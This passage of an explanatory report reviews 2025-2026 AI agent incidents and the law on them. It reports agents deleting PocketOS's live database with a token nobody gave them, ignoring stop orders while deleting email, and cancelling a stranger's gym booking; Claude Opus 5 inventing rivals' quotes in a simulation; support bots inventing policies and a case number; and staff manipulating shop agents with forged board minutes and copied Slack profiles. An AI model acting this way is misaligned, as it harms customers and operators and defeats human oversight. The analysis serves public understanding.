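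By then, the machine had lost more than $1,000. Slashdot's headline puts the loss in the hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation. The console cost far more than the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed, but neither account specifies which.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. The two agents ended the giveaway and for a time rejected requests for discounts. Long then produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all profit-making sales. Cash discussed them with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

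Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. That may have contributed, but the agents also had no reliable way to check whether the board existed. A checkout that refused prices below cost would have protected most of the stock, no matter what the agents concluded.

### Shops and a café in 2026

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive by June 2026. He said in a Fortune article that the machine at Anthropic had done so well within six months that it became "a bit boring", and that humans probably couldn't do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The article gives no sales or profit figures to support this.

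Fortune also ran its own trial, in which about 25 of its staff asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, even after receiving a forged letter on hotel letterhead. The refusals are encouraging, but refusing firearms is easier than refusing a discount, and the original Claudius had also turned down dangerous orders. Vendo did worse at the ordinary work. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then bought everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

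In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude agent called Luna. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that one customer talked Luna into a free sweatshirt, though Luna refused to give a reporter a candle. By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 presumably paid for stock still on the shelves, but SFGate also found that the shop's revenue was far below its token costs, the fees for running the model.

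Luna also had trouble managing staff. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. The dismissal seems reasonable, especially as SFGate reported that the worker had also charged snacks to the store's card. But a manager that needs reminding of its own rules could apply them to one employee and not another.

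Andon Labs' café in Stockholm runs on Google's Gemini, so Claude didn't cause its problems. The café opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. By May, it had taken in just over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). The agent, Mona, had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona could no longer access old orders once they dropped out of its context window. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that needless supplies had used up most of the budget. That seems unfair, since much of the money went on one-time set-up costs.

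The café was still unprofitable in November, seven months after it opened. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, token costs alone equalled or exceeded revenue.

Newer Claude models make plenty of money in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year, and in a competitive version several models run rival machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished ahead of two rivals, with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that it got there partly by cheating, inventing competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and breaking 11 pricing truces. It also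 paid customers almost nothing in refunds. Claudius's generosity hurt only its own shop, but a real agent that behaved this way would make money at the expense of customers and suppliers, and could expose its operator to lawsuits.

An agent could win without the dishonesty. In an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won by offering lower prices, Petersson said in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

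### What playful colleagues can show

Office workers who try to trick a shop for fun are not typical customers. Andon Labs says its machines often face several such attempts a day, and accepts that this makes the tests less realistic. We therefore can't tell from the number of free tungsten cubes how often a commercial agent would give its stock away. But ordinary shoppers also press for better deals, and an employee at Andon Market told Sources that customers regularly haggled with Luna. Anthropic's staff were also fairly harmless, because they mostly wanted a good story, whereas a thief would have kept using any trick that worked.

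Supervision also kept losses down. People copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only the name on a profile, so it couldn't tell the impostors from the employee. Similarly, Meta's assistant sent reset links without checking whose address it had been given. The shop lost nothing on the MacBooks because a person had to approve the final purchase. People were also watching the agent that lost $200 at Anthropic, and it might have lost far more without supervision.

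A commercial operator could also protect its shop better than Anthropic did. Anthropic deliberately added no special defences against manipulation, and one of its managers, Logan Graham, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

The mistakes nobody provoked matter more for commercial use, because they would happen with polite customers too. The second phase suggests that better tools can fix some of them, such as pricing goods without knowing their cost. Newer models still made others in 2026, including Vendo's false purchase records and Mona's duplicate orders.

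The shops are less useful as a test of whether agents can make a profit. Andon Labs told PYMNTS that Andon Market was not a commercial venture, and its store lead told Axios that they were "not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). A human manager might have lost money there too. Anthropic also left the cost of running the model out of its own reports, and on many days that cost was at least as much as the café's revenue.

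In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to other businesses, starting with a waiting list. The platform's agents can use email, phones and bank accounts. Requiring a person's approval stopped the $5 MacBooks, so anyone who hands a business over to these agents will need to decide which actions still require approval.

### How open Anthropic was

Anthropic disclosed much that it could have kept private. It wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", described the invented payment account and the imaginary blazer, and suggested that its own training had made Claude too eager to please. It also let journalists test the machine and publish what they found. Meta, by contrast, gave its fullest account of the Instagram hijackings in legally required notices.

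But Anthropic risked little by being open. The losses were small and fell on the experiment itself, and stories like that of a vending machine claiming to be Soviet are good publicity. The reports are also less precise about money than about the funny incidents. The second gives an 80 percent fall in discounts without the original number, and shows profits only in charts. Both quote selected conversations, and neither includes a count of how often people intervened. Andon Labs was blunter in August 2025, writing that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff.

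## A company database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Nobody had to approve the deletion, whereas at Andon Labs' shops, a requirement for human approval had stopped the sale of $5 MacBooks. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the agent's vendor and Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and some onlookers blamed Crane.

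### One request to Railway

Most of what is known about the deletion comes from Crane's long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane called the best model the industry sold.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use to test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It could have asked Crane what to do, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

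It needed an access token for that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which held the live data. Crane said that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation.

PocketOS's regular backups were lost with the volume. The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, writes that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. Crane's post doesn't mention this, but nine seconds would have left little time to react.

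### Saturday at the rental counters

The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations were gone. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, but Stripe, its payment service, was still billing them. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

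Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a "30-hour outage", but Crane didn't describe one. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old copy and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The service may therefore have been down for less than 30 hours, though reservations were missing for longer.

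On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed to the American broadcaster ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). It is unclear why it had to wait until Sunday. Crane wrote on Saturday that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quoted Cooper's reply: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But on Sunday he praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out".

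Nobody has published a figure for the money lost. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* said no news of car rental disasters had emerged from that weekend, but problems at a few small firms that Saturday would rarely make the news. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, counts PocketOS's own data and revenue as one loss. Whether PocketOS also owed its customers anything would depend on the service levels promised in their contracts.

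### Railway's instant delete

Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they were part of its design and affected every customer with live data there.

His complaint about the instant deletion holds up. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab conceded that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that deleted one through Railway's API, its interface for other software, could not undo it. Abdelwahab explained that customers' automated scripts rely on the API to do what they ask. That is a good reason not to make every program wait for someone to type "DELETE", but scripts would still work if deletions could be undone for two days.

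Cooper's remark that the deletion shouldn't have been possible is harder to accept, because the API worked as Railway had documented. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told this customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted Railway's documentation to support this.

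Crane overstated the problem when he wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab said that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But he admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more power than the job needed. The narrower tokens he describes limit where they work but not which actions they allow there. If PocketOS's web addresses belonged to its live system, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete the database.

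Crane's third complaint was that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable". The recovery shows that a recent copy survived, so the many headlines about an agent destroying all the backups were wrong. But Crane could neither see nor restore that copy, so it was no use to PocketOS until Railway acted.

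### Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS

Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that, in the words Crane quoted, "can stop" actions that might destroy a live system, but they didn't stop this deletion. Crane also listed earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that failure to a critical bug. It isn't clear from Crane's post which of Cursor's protections were switched on at PocketOS, so it is hard to tell whether a guardrail failed or never applied.

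Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and published no reply from either. Leib's article wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product; they are separate companies. Crane put off discussing Anthropic's responsibility until a later post. But the model made the first mistake. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token. If it had stopped and reported the mismatched credential, none of Railway's weaknesses would have mattered that day.

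Critics of PocketOS focused on the agent's access to the live system. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent that access. According to Crane, nobody made such a decision, but the agent had access because it could read the file containing the token. On Railway's forum, a user named sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what the company would do after the incident. One person replied that customers should be fine as long as they didn't leave a key to their live system "in a random file like this guy did".

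"Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," Crane wrote in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. But he denied that the loss was PocketOS's fault, asking whether a driver is to blame when the airbags they paid for turn out not to exist.

The comparison fits Cursor's customers, who had read about guardrails and could reasonably expect some. It fits the backups less well, because Railway had disclosed where it kept them. Information Age reported that Crane was unaware of this. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its own outside Railway, although its customers could not work without that data. A nightly copy stored with another company would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings, regardless of who or what deleted the original.

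*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* describes a layered failure in which the agent could reach a powerful token and a single action could delete both the data and its backups. The agent's bad judgment started the deletion, and PocketOS had left the token within its reach. Railway's instant delete contributed most to the damage. If Railway had delayed the deletion by 48 hours, Crane could have reversed it on Friday afternoon, even with the same agent and token and no other backup.

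### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each new token clearer. The delay was working in August, when a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that volumes were not disappearing. Railway answered that the volumes were still within the 48-hour delay and that it had emailed a link for restoring them.

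This is a good fix because it works whatever the reason for the request. It would also protect against a thief with a stolen token or a tired programmer's mistake, if someone noticed within two days. It would not help if an agent logged in to the database and erased the records one by one, because the volume would not have been deleted.

Abdelwahab also recommended a connection that Railway built for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claimed that this made it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS went straight to the ordinary API, and another agent that finds a powerful token on its user's computer could do the same.

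Tom's Hardware wrote that Abdelwahab's post appeared to admit "some culpability". Cooper was more defensive in a statement to Leib, saying that a customer's rogue AI, using a token with full permissions, had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Cooper added that all the further improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development before the incident.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build and host software in a web browser, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. Replit had fewer others to blame, because it both sold the agent and hosted the database. At PocketOS, by contrast, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the hosting, and PocketOS had stored the token, so each company could partly blame another.

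### "I violated every principle I was given"

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. Its answer began with what seems to be one of its instructions, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued "and that's exactly what I did". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. Crane called this a confession and presented it as "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines drew on it.

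Gizmodo objected that a chatbot can't confess to anything, and that nobody who had just seen one help cause a disaster should expect it to assign blame accurately. There is a technical basis for this objection, because the model produced its explanation the same way it produced all its other text, by predicting what should come next. The conversation already contained a list of rules, a record of the database's deletion and a question from the owner about why it had happened. An apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation, whatever had led to the deletion. The model could reread the record of the session, as Crane could, but it had no dependable way to examine the computation that had produced the request.

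The session's log should record whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, so that part of the confession can be checked. Whether it "guessed" is a claim about cause, which an explanation written afterwards can't establish. Any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, because nobody had yet accused it of anything, though that reasoning might still leave out what mattered.

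The agent also confessed to slightly too much. The only rule it quoted in full forbids destructive git commands. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a volume at Railway isn't a git command. The agent got around this by calling the deletion "far worse" than the git commands. Most people would agree, but the rule didn't mention deleting a volume.

How to prevent a repeat depends on why the agent deleted the live volume. Clearer separation between live and test volumes would help if the agent mistook one for the other, but it might only change which data was lost if the agent would have deleted anything that blocked its task. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists records that would make the case easier to reconstruct, including the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the credential it used, all linked to Railway's logs.

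*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an experimental run that shows why such records are worth having. All twelve of the test database's objects disappeared while an agent was working on it. The traces were consistent with a database that had restarted empty, "not anything the agent did". If somebody had asked the agent why it deleted the data, it might well have apologised for something it probably hadn't done.

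The public record of Replit's deletion is even less detailed. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) rebuilt the sequence of events from published reports and had to mark the model's reasoning as "opaque" because those reports did not include any. Agents have continued to apologise after deleting data. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then said sorry.

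### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her real inbox. She gave it the kind of rule that Crane's agent lacked, telling it to suggest which messages to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting messages without waiting for her approval.

In a post that Willison quoted, Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Compaction happens when a session outgrows the model's context window, and the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it, so an agent that then acts against it isn't disobeying.

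Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had behaved well, Goldman (2026) reported. The test inbox was small, which probably explains why the trial never exposed the problem. Crane's agent had also been working in a test environment, but the danger came from a token that gave it access outside that environment.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, with a note in its commands to "keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb". The orders to stop were new, so compaction should not have removed them. The software may have held them back until the agent finished the commands it was running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

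Even Yue wasn't sure she had found the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one. Her account is more useful than the one Crane's agent gave, partly because she admits this uncertainty.

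Reports disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but it is another of the monitor's machine-written summaries. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" the emails. Yue's joke that it would "speedrun deleting your inbox", quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests the number was large but doesn't give a figure.

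Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake," whereas Crane had blamed his vendors. She was somewhat hard on herself, since few owners would guess that a long inbox can make an agent lose an instruction. But she could have prevented the loss without knowing anything about compaction, by giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it. The agent only had to suggest deletions, and the mail service would have enforced that limit even if a summary left out her instruction.

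### A stranger's place on the waiting list

The Australian gym booking also involved OpenClaw, but the person who lost something had never used an agent. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins first reported the story for Australia's ABC News on 10 August 2026. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives many of the details.

A man identified only as Andrew had asked his agent to book morning classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one of them and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that the gym's software didn't check for authorization before cancelling other people's reservations. It had "tested this" on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, so Andrew was now third.

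Andrew told the agent to undo the change. It couldn't, because the software did check who was asking when someone made a booking or joined a waiting list. The agent could remove a stranger from the list but not put them back, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the end. Railway had a similar inconsistency. Its website had a safeguard on an action, but its API had none on the same action.

Accounts conflict on whether the agent cancelled the booking before or after Andrew asked about the list, so it is unclear whether it misread him. The Next Web, citing ABC News, puts the cancellation first. Information Age puts Andrew's question first, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise described the removal as an unintended way of achieving what the user had requested. If Andrew asked first, the agent treated "is this possible?" as permission to try it on a real person, much as Fowler's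 agent bought eggs when asked to find them. If the agent cancelled first, it had no request to misread and was testing a stranger's booking on its own initiative.

The security researcher Florian Roth put more of the responsibility on Andrew, who had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. That is fair regarding the waiting list, if the request came first. But asking whether something can be done is very different from asking for another customer to be removed, and Andrew tried to reverse the removal as soon as he found out.

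Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The messages ABC News published make the story more credible, but they are the agent's own description of what it did. The gym's software company, which could confirm the cancellation from its records, told ABC News it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Anthropic, whose Claude model Andrew was reportedly using, did not respond.

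OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun" and could have happened with other agent software. He added that the latest models from the leading developers would usually refuse to behave this way. That may be true, but Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model when it deleted PocketOS's database using a token that nobody had given it.

Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now ends every request to an agent by telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This takes little effort and may often work, but Yue gave the same kind of instruction. The gym's software company could protect all its customers by checking that each cancellation request comes from the person who made the booking before acting on it.

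Andrew had the agent write to the company about the flaw, and approved the email before it went out. Nobody seems to have told the person who had been first in the queue.

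## How firms disclaimed responsibility, and what the law says

Railway's chief executive blamed a customer's rogue AI for the loss of PocketOS's database, but there is no public sign that a court has considered that explanation. Air Canada made a related argument to a tribunal in a dispute over a chatbot's advice, and lost in February 2024. The chatbot was not an AI agent, since it only answered in text, but companies, lawyers and journalists still cite the ruling when a firm's software misleads a customer.

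### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site that said customers could not claim the fare after travelling.

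Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon and did not refund the fare difference.

Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that the airline was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

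Later accounts often attribute that idea to the airline itself. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, quotes "responsible for its own actions" as Air Canada's argument, but the words are Rivers's interpretation. The airline's actual argument was broader and, taken literally, would also have excused it for anything its human staff told a passenger.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including both the chatbot's answers and ordinary pages. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and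 another was not, so they did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because the tribunal made two C$10 addition errors. Moffatt had overpaid by C$670.88, according to the tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes.

### What the ruling left open

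The ruling settled what Air Canada owed Moffatt. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision and does not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere. In an email to a legal discussion group, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada may not concern AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have followed a script. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, calls the ruling a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

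Two of the airline's possible defences remain untested. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline. He also did not specify how much care would have been enough. A company that tests its bot thoroughly, corrects known errors and still gets an occasional invented answer could argue that it was not negligent. Rivers's remark that a company is responsible for all the information on its website weighs against that argument, but negligent misrepresentation still requires carelessness.

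The ruling is useful to customers mainly as a persuasive example. A passenger in another country can't rely on it as law, but a company will find it embarrassing to repeat Air Canada's argument.

### Blaming the settings, or another company

Few companies have argued that their software is responsible for its own actions. More often, they have said that the AI worked properly and something else failed. Meta, for example, wrote to state attorneys general that its support assistant had "functioned as intended". This defence can be fair if a different company controlled the part that failed, or if the user got exactly what they asked for and later regretted it, but Meta controlled both the assistant and the check that failed.

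In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted Amazon's cloud service, an episode ICAEW includes in a collection of cautionary tales about agents. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. Amazon may be right about the cause, but the user was one of its own engineers, so it was still responsible for the disruption.

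It is fairer for a vendor to blame an outside customer's settings when the product is safe by default, as OpenClaw's control panel was, than when the vendor left a protection off by default, as with OpenClaw's sandbox.

PocketOS and Railway both blamed another company, which is reasonable when arguing over how to divide a loss but less reasonable as a reply to the customers who suffered it. The car rental firms that lost their bookings had no say in which agent PocketOS used or where it kept its backups. PocketOS could compensate them first and then try to recover the money from its suppliers, as far as its contracts allowed.

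### A refund of $0

In 2026, a user of the AI agent OpenClaw asked its creator, Peter Steinberger, for a refund after it made errors in financial documents. Claw Times, summarising a Business Insider article, reports that the user had spent more than eight hours setting OpenClaw up to work on confidential board papers, then more hours correcting the results. The user complained of incorrect figures, invented data, contradictions and wrong calculations.

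Steinberger posted the request on X and offered to return everything the user had paid. He joked that he "felt generous" and had "rounded up to zero", since OpenClaw is free and the user had paid nothing.

OpenClaw's licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims its authors' liability for claims or damages connected with its use. Such terms are common in free software. When one commenter replied that the request was "not as silly as it sounds" because many countries provide remedies for damages, Steinberger pointed to the licence. Another commenter suspected that the user's own OpenClaw agent had written the request, and Steinberger thought this very likely.

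The joke was unkind, but Steinberger had the better argument. People who publish free software would struggle to continue if every user could make them pay for a mistake. Claw Times says the user asked for a "token refund". If that means the fees for running the language model, the user had probably paid them to the model's supplier, so Steinberger had nothing to return. The user had also chosen to give an experimental agent documents that had to be accurate.

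An "as is" clause is a weaker defence for a company that charges for a product and advertises it as suitable for sensitive work. A business that builds a paid service on OpenClaw can't expect its customers to treat it as a hobby project just because some of the code is free. The licence also binds only people who accepted it. The stranger who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list had never used OpenClaw, so its terms could not have taken away any claim that person might have.

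### When the bot makes something up

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, whose coding agent later deleted PocketOS's database, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. Those who asked why received an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a customer support bot and the policy did not exist, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Users complained online, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

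Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," in a post quoted by eWeek, and told customers they could use Cursor on several machines. He blamed an incorrect answer from a "front-line AI support bot" and apologised. A fault in how Cursor handled login sessions had caused the logouts, as Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* also reported. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that Cursor promised refunds to affected users and began to label replies written by AI. Particle.news is an aggregator, and Goldman's article mentions neither step.

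Truell said accurately that the bot had made up the false statement, and he said it to correct the error, not to avoid paying anyone. But Cursor had decided to let a bot answer customers under a human name. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told other companies to learn from this. She wrote that AI makes mistakes and can't take responsibility for them, so the company is responsible, and that users hate a machine that poses as a person.

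Who Gives A Crap, an Australian toilet paper seller, had a similar problem in July 2026. It emailed subscribers that prices would rise "by a few dollars". Because of a typo, one customer's email listed the change as 48 rolls for $66 to 24 rolls for $69.50. That would have more than doubled the price per roll, from $1.38 to $2.90, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The new price was actually for 48 rolls, an increase of about 5 percent.

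When the customer questioned the change, an AI agent replied as the "Customer Happiness Team", confirming the wrong number and apologising for "unclear messaging". After the news site SmartCompany reported the story, the company said it had shut the agent down immediately, sent the customer a correction, and found and fixed the cause. It was still considering what role AI should have in customer support.

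In their headlines, Mitchell calls this lying and CXM says the agent "wouldn't back down". Both are too harsh, since the accounts describe only one wrong confirmation, and the agent didn't invent the number, which came from the company's own email. The agent should have checked the customer's question against the price list or passed it to a person. If it had no access to the price list, Who Gives A Crap had given it a job it could not do properly.

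Cursor and Who Gives A Crap lost little by admitting their mistakes because each false statement had been to the customer's disadvantage. Cursor withdrew an invented restriction, and Who Gives A Crap withdrew a price rise it had never intended. Air Canada's chatbot, however, had promised money to a customer, Moffatt. The airline also admitted the mistake, but it wanted Moffatt to bear the cost.

"The bot made it up" is a fair explanation if the company corrects the statement before anyone acts on it, but once someone has, the company should do more than explain. For example, a Cursor customer who bought a second subscription to use a second computer would have needed a refund as well as an apology.

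A worthless answer can still harm a customer by making them wait. In April 2026, Meta's support assistant told Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, that it was passing his problem to a human, and gave him a case number. Mitchell reports that the assistant later said it had made up the number. Bennett had already spent days asking for a person.

### When a bot's promise binds the company

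The doctrine of apparent authority can bind a company to a promise its bot made, even if the company argues that nobody authorised it. If a shop puts a clerk behind the counter and the clerk offers a 10 percent discount against the manager's orders, the customer can usually hold the shop to it. The same doctrine can leave a cardholder paying for an agent's purchase.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, argues that American courts should apply the same principle to customer service bots because businesses speak through the tools they deploy. It adds that waiting for new laws could leave customers with different rights in different states.

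Under the Restatement of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a computer program cannot legally be an agent, because an agent has to be a person or organisation. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so apparent authority applies to a bot only by analogy. This doesn't necessarily help the company, since a business that uses an instrument to make offers can hardly argue that the instrument exceeded its authority.

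American law on electronic contracts takes a similar approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract. It also covers a program that deals with a human, so it could apply to the agent that agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship at Davos, if the law of one of those states governed the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract just because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

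That last condition is open to dispute. The drafters of the 1999 act explained that a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. This made sense for software that took orders on a website, because the programmer had decided in advance what it could accept. An AI agent may agree to something that neither its operator nor its vendor considered. Most lawyers would still start by attributing the agreement to the operator, who chose to let the agent negotiate. But an operator whose agent followed instructions planted by a stranger would have a better case that the agreement was not theirs.

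The 1999 act also has a rule for mistakes. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated site can escape the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return anything they received and have not benefited from it. The rule doesn't help in many of these cases because it covers errors a person makes while dealing with somebody else's program, not errors made by the person's own agent.

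Courts can also refuse to enforce a bargain when one side knew, or should have known, that the other had made a mistake. Mitchell mentions the example of a customer who tricks a car dealer's bot into offering a Chevrolet for $1. That customer cannot believe that the dealer means it. Moffatt's case was much stronger because a 90-day period for claiming a refund is plausible.

Harder cases fall between these two. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a February 2026 Reddit post by someone seeking British legal advice after their shop's bot offered a customer 80 percent off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. If that was the price before the discount, honouring the offer would cost the shop at least £6,400. The transcript would matter more than the size of the discount. Shops do sometimes sell old stock at 80 percent off, so a customer who simply received the offer might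 reasonably believe it, but one who had spent an hour coaxing it out of the bot would have a weaker claim.

### California bars one defence

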